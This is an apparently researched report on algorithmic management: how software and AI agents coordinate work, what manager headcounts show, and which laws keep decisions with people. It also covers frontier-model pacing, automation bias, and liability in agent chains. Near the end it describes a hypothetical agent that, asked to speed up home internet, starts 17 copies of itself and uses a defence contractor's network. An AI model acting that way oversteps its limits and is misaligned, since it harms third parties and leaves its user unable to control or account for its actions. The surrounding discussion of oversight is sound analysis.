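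Such conflicts aren't inevitable. Milanez, an OECD researcher, ran an experiment with workers at three German manufacturers using a simulated management system. Workers, managers and works councils agreed on designs they thought would improve the jobs and keep the productivity gains. The result suggests that people can influence such software before it starts running, although agreeing about a simulation is easier than agreeing about a system the company has already paid for.

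### How common it is

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It asked about 15 kinds of tool, from software that draws up rotas to software that monitors the tone of phone calls. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives these results:

| Share of managers whose firm uses tools that | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
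|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

Across all six countries, more firms used software to reward good work (23%) than to penalize poor work (14%).

Surveys of workers give lower figures. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports a 2024–25 survey covering every EU member state. Software set the schedules of 24% of workers and assigned tasks to 21%. Only 2% were subject to all the main types of digital monitoring and algorithmic management at once. The two surveys can both be right, because if a firm uses software to schedule 20 of its 100 employees, its manager will report using the tool, but only those 20 will report being scheduled by it.

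Control is much tighter on websites where people sell work remotely. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes a survey of almost 4,000 such workers in 15 EU countries. About 43% worked under what Eurofound calls comprehensive control, which combines heavy surveillance, rankings, little choice of task and penalties for poor performance. So did over half of the software developers and technology consultants. Eurofound suggests that platforms exert this control by breaking professional services into specific tasks. If so, software can direct skilled work once somebody has divided it up, though the survey covers only work that clients were already willing to buy in pieces.

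### Which people kept real authority

Managers who use these tools mostly like them. In the OECD survey, 60% thought the tools improved their decisions, and managers generally reported having more information, speed and autonomy. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, a manager who can't follow a recommendation has formal authority over it but little real authority. The survey covered only people who still had management jobs, so it excluded anyone whose job the software had replaced.

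The change is bigger in ride-hailing, where drivers have no human supervisor on an ordinary trip. The authority a supervisor might have had now belongs largely to the people who design the scores and set the limits. Those people vary in how well they understand the software. Lyft's engineers decided against using deep learning to estimate the value of each place because they thought it wasn't transparent enough for such an important system. Uber's later system does use a deep neural network. Its staff check the estimates against what drivers earned, and if accuracy drops, the matching software automatically relies on the estimates less. These safeguards protect Uber against bad estimates, but they don't show why the network values one street more than another.

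Senior managers kept the right to decide what to launch, but a good test result makes some of these decisions easy, since few would reject a change worth $30 million a year. Managers have more influence when they choose what the test will measure. If the test counts drivers' pay only while they are driving, a change that makes them wait longer may look harmless to everyone who has to approve it.

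### Where AI agents differ

Ride-hailing almost reverses the proposed division of labour. People own the company and choose its aims, software coordinates the work, and other people carry out the bounded tasks. Drivers also handle much of the work outside those tasks, such as dealing with a closed road or an ill passenger. If AI agents do the tasks as well, somebody has to plan for such problems or wait for the agents to report them.

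Lyft's matching software also has very few options. It can pair a driver with a passenger or leave them both waiting. It can't hire anyone or sign a contract, whereas Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, could do both. A general agent can pursue its aim in ways its owner never considered, which makes a badly chosen measure more dangerous.

The most important difference is that people at Lyft did all the work of changing the measure. They noticed that the old method worked badly when drivers were scarce, invented a new score, designed the test and interpreted the results. General AI agents can already attempt each of those jobs. Lyft's software could only match drivers, so it could not have replaced the people who set its aims. The fact that those people kept their role therefore tells us little about whether they would keep it alongside agents that can plan.

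As in the ten-agent shop, faster planning wouldn't produce evidence sooner. The market took two or three hours to settle after each switch during Lyft's test, so the company needed weeks of trips to get a reliable answer. People could use that time to decide whether they wanted a new scoring rule at all.

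## Employment and company records on managers' work

AI agents can plan in ways that Lyft's software couldn't. If firms are now using them to coordinate work, those firms should need fewer managers, or each manager should oversee more people.

### Counting managers

The United States had 21.2 million managers in the third quarter of 2026, up from 20.9 million a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker*. Total employment fell by about 700,000 over the same period, so managers' share of all workers rose from 12.8% to 13.0%. The bureau updated its population estimates in January, which can shift the totals but probably affects the share less.

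FRED's *Employed full time*, from the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, goes back further. It covers only full-time employees.

| Year | All managers | Computer and information systems managers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.9 million | 675,000 |
| 2022 | 14.9 million | 732,000 |
| 2023 | 15.8 million | 781,000 |
| 2024 | 15.5 million | 712,000 |
| 2025 | 15.6 million | 636,000 |

The number of managers grew by 1.8 million between 2021 and 2023, and only about a tenth of that increase has since disappeared. Technology departments are an exception. According to FRED, the number of computer and information systems managers fell by 145,000 in two years, to below its 2021 level. Nearly half of that drop came in 2024, before Claude Code and similar agents were on sale. AI may have contributed to the rest, though the yearly figures for such a small occupation are rough because they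 come from a sample survey.

The data firm Live Data Technologies found that the number of managers fell by 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Rhythms, a software company. FRED's figure instead rose by 4.5% between 2022 and 2025. Both could be right if the private count overrepresents large office-based companies, where the best-known cuts took place.

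Some of the recorded growth in management jobs may come from changes in job titles. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* summarizes a *Washington Post* analysis of census data, which found that white-collar management jobs have kept growing while the number of foremen and team leads has fallen since about 2000. Economists told the newspaper that many employers had renamed supervisors as managers, often with the same pay and duties.

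### A few very large teams

Gallup, a polling company, asks American managers how many people report to them. Harter reports in *Span of Control* that the average rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, but the median stayed at five or six, so the typical manager's team is about the same size as before. Most of the increase in the average came from teams of 25 or more, whose share rose by two percentage points. For example, if two managers in every hundred went from six reports to 60, the average would rise by just over one and the median wouldn't move.

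Gallup also found that 97% of managers do some work besides managing, and that it takes up a median of 40% of their time. The number of managers is therefore a poor measure of how much managing gets done. A firm could dismiss a tenth of its managers and get the same amount of coordination by taking other work off the rest. According to Harter, though, firms that widen teams without reducing managers' other work risk making those managers worse at managing.

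### Interest rates and pandemic hiring

Job advertisements seem to show a much bigger change. Quartz, citing the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, reports that US advertisements for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than at their peak in April 2022. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the decline began before most employers had any AI that could write a status report. The peak came a month after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates, at the end of a period of unusually heavy hiring.

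Australia's timing was similar. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Job Vacancies, Australia* shows that total vacancies peaked in May 2022, the month the central bank first raised rates, and were 28.6% lower by February 2026. In the Northern Territory, home to about 1% of Australians, advertisements for managers fell by 8.8% in the year to July 2026, compared with 7.9% for all jobs and 13.4% for professionals, according to the Northern Territory Department of Treasury and Finance's *Internet job vacancy report* (2026). These figures don't suggest that employers there singled out managers.

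Companies' own accounts give AI a small role in job cuts and weak hiring. Statistics Canada found that about 6% of businesses using AI had cut jobs because of it, a share that held steady across two survey periods. This figure doesn't show how many jobs they cut or whether the jobs were managers'. In Koopman (2026), *'AI is not killing all these jobs'*, LinkedIn's UK head said AI wasn't the main reason for Britain's hiring slump. LinkedIn has an interest in saying so because its owner, Microsoft, sells AI, but the claim fits the timing of the slump.

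A survey of more than 16,000 workers in 11 countries by the consulting firm Korn Ferry suggests that cuts to management are common. InternetUA's *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (2026) reports that 42% of companies had cut management posts in two years. Companies wanted lower costs and faster decisions as well as the benefits of automation. Among the managers who remained, 55% reported exhaustion, and 39% of workers felt disoriented because they had too few managers. The national number of managers can still rise despite these cuts, because other firms may be hiring managers, and a firm that cuts one layer can add managers elsewhere.

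To separate AI from other causes more carefully, *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares the same US occupation in different industries, such as bookkeepers in insurance and in trucking. If AI replaces people who carry out work more than people who judge it, occupations that consist mostly of carrying out work should shrink fastest in the industries that use the most AI. A cause that affects bookkeepers everywhere wouldn't produce that pattern. The paper didn't find the pattern across 198 industries. Its main measure of AI use was the share of AI specialists an industry employed in 2016, which is only a rough guide to who uses AI now, but measuring actual adoption gave the same result. National job figures therefore don't yet show AI moving people from carrying out work to judging it, or replacing managers.

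### Less project management with an AI assistant

Studies of individual workers can detect changes that don't affect job titles. GitHub gave maintainers of the most popular open-source projects free access to Copilot, its AI coding assistant. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann et al., 2024) compared maintainers just above the cutoff for free access with otherwise similar maintainers just below it. The data covered about 187,000 developers over two years.

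Access to Copilot raised coding's share of developers' activity by about 12% and lowered project management's share by about 25%. Developers also worked alone more, and the effects were larger for those who were less skilled. A likely explanation is that developers who can get answers from software have less reason to ask colleagues, so there is less to coordinate.

This is good evidence about cause and effect because the cutoff determined who got the assistant, but it is weaker evidence about companies. Open-source maintainers can often neglect project management without a boss noticing, while a firm usually has to get somebody else to do it. Copilot at the time also mostly suggested code as a person typed, whereas Claude Code users mostly plan and leave the coding to the agent. A developer who moves from Copilot to a team of agents may therefore go back to spending more time on coordination.

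In *AI and jobs* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to employment records. They found that AI chatbots had created new tasks at work but had not broadly changed the labour market. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't cover the effects of agents since then.

### Meta removes managers and asks for some back

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has cut management twice. In 2023 it asked many managers and directors to either leave or take jobs without direct reports, which it called "flattening". In May 2026 it cut about 8,000 employees, roughly 10% of its workforce, and dropped plans to fill 6,000 vacancies. The job cuts affected managers disproportionately. Tronco (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that the company expected flatter teams to decide faster and to help offset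 the cost of its investments in AI.

A company can dismiss a manager because software now does the manager's work, or because it needs the salary to pay for data centres. Newspapers may describe both as AI job cuts, but only the first depends on AI being good at coordination. Meta's 2023 cuts came before AI agents could have replaced many managers, so the company evidently wanted fewer managers even without AI to do their work.

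Earlier in 2026, Meta moved about 7,000 people into a new division called Applied AI, including former managers who no longer led anyone. By September it was asking some staff there whether they would like to manage people again, according to four people who spoke to *Business Insider*. Returning to management was voluntary, and neither Tronco's article nor those four people said how many staff were involved, so this may be a small correction. A new division of 7,000 people would also need some managers regardless of what AI could do.

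It does fit a prediction from economic theory, though. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm in which junior staff pass difficult problems to experts. As AI improves, the number of juniors per expert first falls and then rises. In some versions, this is because AI leaves juniors less skilled, so they send more problems upwards until the AI gets good enough to solve those too. In another, AI first reduces the number of juniors, but the firm still needs nearly as many experts. In either case, a firm that removes its experts early creates a queue of unsolved problems and unchecked work. Meta's rebuilding would be better evidence for the model if it spread beyond one division.

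### Block's shorter chain of command

Block, a payments company, has been more explicit about replacing hierarchy. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, dismissed about 4,000 people in 2026. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that he justified the dismissals by saying that the chain of command slowed down information and that the company should have fewer bosses.

That can explain only part of what Block did. The company cut nearly half its staff, and managers make up about 13% of American workers. Unless Block had a far larger share of managers than that, most of the people who left weren't managers. If a firm dismissed managers and other staff in equal proportions, it would be much smaller, but each remaining manager would oversee as many people on average as before.

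Block has also changed how it works. In July it released Buzz, a workspace that AI agents join as members alongside employees. PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) reports that Buzz logs everything an agent does under that agent's own identity. This could replace some of what middle managers do, since an executive can check a project's progress in the log instead of waiting for three people to pass on a summary. Rogelberg's *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (2026) reports that by October, Block's finance and operations chief, Amrita Ahuja, was saying that agents had begun to appear on organization charts.

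In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before the cuts, and that other businesses could copy it (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). He may be right about the speed, but he was presenting the company's results to investors, and Block's programmers had also gained better AI tools. To find out whether removing managers helped, Block would need to compare teams that had the same tools, some with a manager and some without. It would also need to count faults and abandoned products, because a team can release things faster by checking them less.

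### Managers without the title

Coordination work can also remain after the managers who did it are gone. Rhythms describes a reorganization that removed two layers of management. Within a quarter, one person was doing all the chasing for updates that those layers used to share. Rhythms sells software for this problem, so it would notice such cases, but the story is easy to believe.

AI agents could spread managers' work across many more people. Suppose the housewares shop grows and now has a floor manager and six clerks. The manager works 40 hours a week and, like Gallup's median manager, spends 24 of them managing. The owner then buys AI agents and dismisses the manager and four of the clerks. The two remaining clerks each spend 15 hours a week giving the agents jobs and checking the results. In the shop's records, the number of managers has fallen from one to zero, while the time staff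 spend coordinating has risen from 24 hours a week to 30.

Hale (2026), in *9 in 10 HR leaders believe AI will create new entry-level roles*, reports that 94% of HR leaders surveyed expected AI to create new entry-level jobs, mostly centred on managing and supervising AI. This is a forecast, and the people making it may not control the hiring budget.

Job advertisements provide some evidence about what employers want now. Revelio Labs' *AI is increasing the value of leadership* (2026) found that US advertisements asking for leadership skills fell by 8% in a year, while other advertisements fell by 20%. More than 36% of advertisements now ask for leadership, and these figures imply that about 33% did a year earlier. The increase in share was largest for middle-management jobs, and larger in occupations more exposed to AI.

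Revelio Labs suggests that firms using AI need more people to coordinate and oversee work. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that firms in a slump stop hiring beginners first. Revelio Labs also reports that job advertisements mentioning leadership offer about 40% more pay than others at the same level of seniority, up from almost nothing in early 2023. Leadership is unlikely to have become that much more valuable in under three years, so the kinds of job that mention it have probably changed too.

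Records of what people do with AI show their tasks more directly. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) sorts messages sent to the business version of ChatGPT into 60 kinds of task and compares managers with non-managers. But it infers who is a manager from job titles, so a clerk who spends 15 hours a week directing agents would count as a non-manager. A survey would avoid this problem if it asked people how many hours they spend assigning and checking the work of other people or AI agents.

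### Headcount and the top-level objective

Even a perfect count of hours spent coordinating would be weak evidence of who holds a company's top-level objective. Meta and Block both removed managers because their chief executives, Zuckerberg and Dorsey, wanted to, so both clearly still had the authority to reorganize their companies. Shortening the chain of command might increase a chief executive's authority, since fewer people can delay or soften an instruction. It might also reduce that authority, if a chief executive with far more direct reports has to rely on whatever an AI system includes in its summary.

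Managers who approve AI plans without studying them also keep their titles, so the government's survey would still count them as managers. A log like Buzz's could be more informative if it also recorded people's decisions, because Block could then count how many of the agents' goals came from a person and how often someone changed a plan before the agents carried it out.

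## Laws and company rules that reserve decisions for people

Some laws require a person to hold a position or make a decision, even if software could do the work more cheaply. Meta and Block, for example, could remove thousands of managers because their chief executives wanted to, but they could not have removed their boards of directors. Such laws could keep people in charge of a firm's aims where competition would otherwise lead the firm to replace them, as long as those people actually make the decisions.

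### Human directors

Delaware is the legal home of many large American companies. Its law puts a board in charge of each corporation, and *How to Count AIs* notes that the directors must be natural persons, or human beings. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be a natural person. If the housewares shop is a British company, its owner could be that director and still live in Portugal.

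A company's board can leave most of the work to others. Delaware law lets it delegate many of its powers to committees of directors, but a committee can't change the company's bylaws or approve a merger that needs a shareholder vote. These rules don't stop a board from letting software set prices or draft the company's strategy.

Courts expect directors to know what they are approving. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found a board grossly negligent for agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without studying the written agreement. After one trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English judge held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it, and must keep learning enough about the business to do so.

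The personal risk to a careless director is often small, though. In 1986 Delaware began letting companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies adopted this protection. Directors may also rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care, and it isn't settled whether an AI system counts as an expert. So although company law gives people formal authority over a company's biggest decisions, a board could read only a summary before each meeting and let AI choose nearly every subgoal.

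Other kinds of company have looser rules. A Delaware limited liability company needs no board, and another company can manage it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern, cited in *How to Count AIs*, has argued that software could already control a legal entity through private agreements.

### Companies with AI managers

*How to Count AIs* goes further and proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to identify themselves. They would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and no action would legally count as the company's without it. The manager could then give other AI agents limited permissions, such as the right to spend £4,000 on kettles.

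This would make it easier to find a person behind an AI agent's actions, but people would largely give up the open-ended goal. The article predicts that an A-corp's goals would generally match those of its top AI managers. The law would influence those managers mainly through money. Nearly any goal takes money and computing power, so a manager pursuing one has a reason to avoid paying damages.

That incentive is weak if the company owns very little. An A-corp with £5,000 in the bank can lose only that much whether it causes a £10,000 fire or a £100,000 one, unless the law also makes it buy insurance. Its owners might have to pay too, but only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

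### Closing a driver's account

European law reserves some much smaller decisions for people. The EU's data protection law limits when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect people. The Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking this rule between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped doing this and appealed against the fine. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair as saying a person should have reviewed these decisions first.

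A firm might try to get around such a rule by having somebody click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. A 2023 ruling on credit scores by the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. According to Meelo, a company that sells identity checks, the court held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority as well as formal authority.

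The EU's Platform Work Directive, which it adopted in 2024, is stricter. It covers companies that organize work through apps. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". Platforms must also:

- employ enough people to oversee their software, with the training and authority to overrule it
- protect those people from dismissal or other punishment for doing that job
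- give a worker written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks
- evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

The directive leaves matching and pricing to software, although platforms have to explain the main factors behind those decisions. It reserves for people the rare decisions that are very costly to workers. A firm that cared only about profit might not keep a person involved in them, because the worker bears most of the cost of a mistake. Suppose half of all account closures are wrong, and each wrong one costs the driver €2,000 and the platform €20. A €30 review that caught every mistake would save the driver an average of €1,000 per closure, but the platform only €10.

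Mistaken deactivations seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. That is about one worker in seven, though the figures rely on workers' own accounts.

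EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and a few others already had some of the rules. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. EU directives generally don't bind private companies until countries put them into national law, so a driver in Berlin can't yet use this one against a platform. The older data protection law still applies.

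American lawmakers have proposed similar rules. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Where an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review its output and look at other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its restrictions were too broad. A federal bill from 2023, the No Robot Bosses Act, expired without a vote. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring or dismissal and required them to tell workers when they use it, but the state doesn't require a person to make the decision.

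Andon Labs might have satisfied California's rule when its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker who was often late. The EU directive wouldn't apply, because the shop isn't a labour platform.

### Waiting before using a new model

AI companies have begun to limit their own use of AI to build better AI. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and would let a government agency lengthen the wait.

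Amodei worries that AI models might eventually build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. Delaying the use of a new model in AI research gives people time to study it before it speeds up the next round, though the delay doesn't require a person to decide anything. Older models can continue the research in the meantime.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time this would buy:

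| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very uncertain results. The estimate for the longer wait is also generous, because it assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) gets a similarly modest figure for the 14-day wait, calculating that six more generations of models would add 84 days even if no progress happened during the waits. His main objection is that this delay is far too short when Anthropic could stop building such dangerous AI altogether, which he thinks it should do even if its competitors continue. He also criticizes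 Amodei for not adopting the longer wait unless there are guarantees that competitors will do the same.

### When rivals have to follow the same rule

Waiting alone costs a firm much more than waiting together with its rivals. Suppose the housewares shop and its rival each make £450 a week when AI sets their prices without review. Reviewing the price changes takes £10 of an owner's time. If only one owner reviews them, that shop also loses £60 a week because it reacts more slowly, and the other shop gains £50. The shop's weekly profit is then:

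| | Rival reviews | Rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| Shop reviews | £440 | £380 |
| Shop doesn't review | £500 | £450 |

Suppose each owner would give up £30 a week to keep making these decisions. They would both be happier if both reviewed, since that costs each only £10. But an owner whose rival reviews can make an extra £60 by stopping, and reviewing alone costs £70. Both amounts are more than £30, so both owners stop.

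A legal penalty that costs an owner more than £40 a week on average would make reviewing the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors visit one week in 20, the fine has to be more than £800. The rule has disadvantages for other people, such as customers who wait longer for price cuts. It also fails if customers can buy from an online seller in a country without the rule.

AI companies have the same problem with foreign competitors. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. So a US law would not be enough without an international agreement.

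One firm's restraint can still influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. This seems more likely to spread practices that are easy to adopt than a wait that would make a company lose its lead.

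A firm that goes first can also limit its risk. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, favours a pause that ends if nobody else joins. For the shop, a four-week trial would cost the owner £160, after subtracting the £30 a week that making the decisions is worth to the owner. If the rival then joined, each owner would be £20 a week better off than if neither reviewed, so the first owner would recover the £160 in eight weeks. But both owners would still be tempted to stop reviewing, and each would need a way to tell whether the other had stopped.

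Scott Alexander has defended nearly the opposite plan for AI companies. He argues that if there is no common pause, the careful companies should move as fast as they can and spend their lead on safety. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in practice this is much the same as racing in the belief that you are the good guys. The plan does depend on a company giving up its lead later, when rivals are close behind and the temptation to keep going is greatest.

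### Approving what a machine recommends

Even if the law requires a person to decide, that person may simply agree with the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
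|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A check on the shop's kettle orders cost £3 and saved £5 if the employee caught half the errors. An employee who caught only 20% would save £2, so the shop would be better off without the check.

*ProPublica* reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figures are right, the software was making decisions that formally belonged to the doctors.

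*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Green argued that the policies make faulty software look acceptable and let agencies and software makers avoid responsibility for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person who takes the blame for a system they have little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The driver had been looking at a phone, but Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

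The law firm DLA Piper describes human review as fragile when reviewers have little time, information or practical authority, but it can work under better conditions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-protection staff in Pennsylvania who had other information about each case. A fault in their software gave some families the wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

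The Platform Work Directive's rules on staffing, training and protection from dismissal are meant to let human reviewers make real decisions, but the requirement to have "enough people" is hard to enforce. Regulators could test a platform's reviewers by giving them some proposed account closures known to be wrong and counting how many they reject. If reviewers approve nearly everything and half of the drivers who appeal win, the reviewers are approving closures without judging them.

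### Who answers for a chain of agents

Identifying who made a decision is harder when AI agents hand work to each other. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the systems has used a defence contractor's network. The user agreed to the job but declined to read the details, and some of the AI agents involved no longer exist.

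*Intelligent AI Delegation* explains how a chain can go wrong without any agent disobeying. People who accept an authority have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they follow without thinking. Suppose the shop's owner asks for a safety-certified kettle for £13 or less. The ordering agent asks another firm's agent for "a standard kettle for £13 or less", and that agent asks a third for the cheapest one. Each request looks harmless, so nobody questions it, and the shop ends up with kettles that catch fire. The paper recommends that agents stop and query requests that are ambiguous in context. It also proposes "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either take responsibility for everything that follows or go back to a person for authority.

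An AI agent can't pay for damage it causes, so the law has to hold a person or company responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

When several companies are in the chain, who has to pay depends largely on whether the law requires proof of fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports Amodei's proposal that AI companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. Under that rule, a court would have to work out which of the three agents should have kept the words "safety-certified" and who was responsible for that agent. British product liability law doesn't require proof of fault for faulty goods. If the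 shop imported the kettles, it has to pay for the kitchen even if it did nothing wrong, and can then try to recover the money from the other firms.

Chains of human employers cause similar problems. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) discuss German food delivery platforms, where subcontractors formally employ the workers. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested making platforms employ them directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that banning subcontracted labour would help. A firm that was responsible for every agent in its chain would likewise have a reason to keep the chain short, or to have a person check the kettles before they went on sale.
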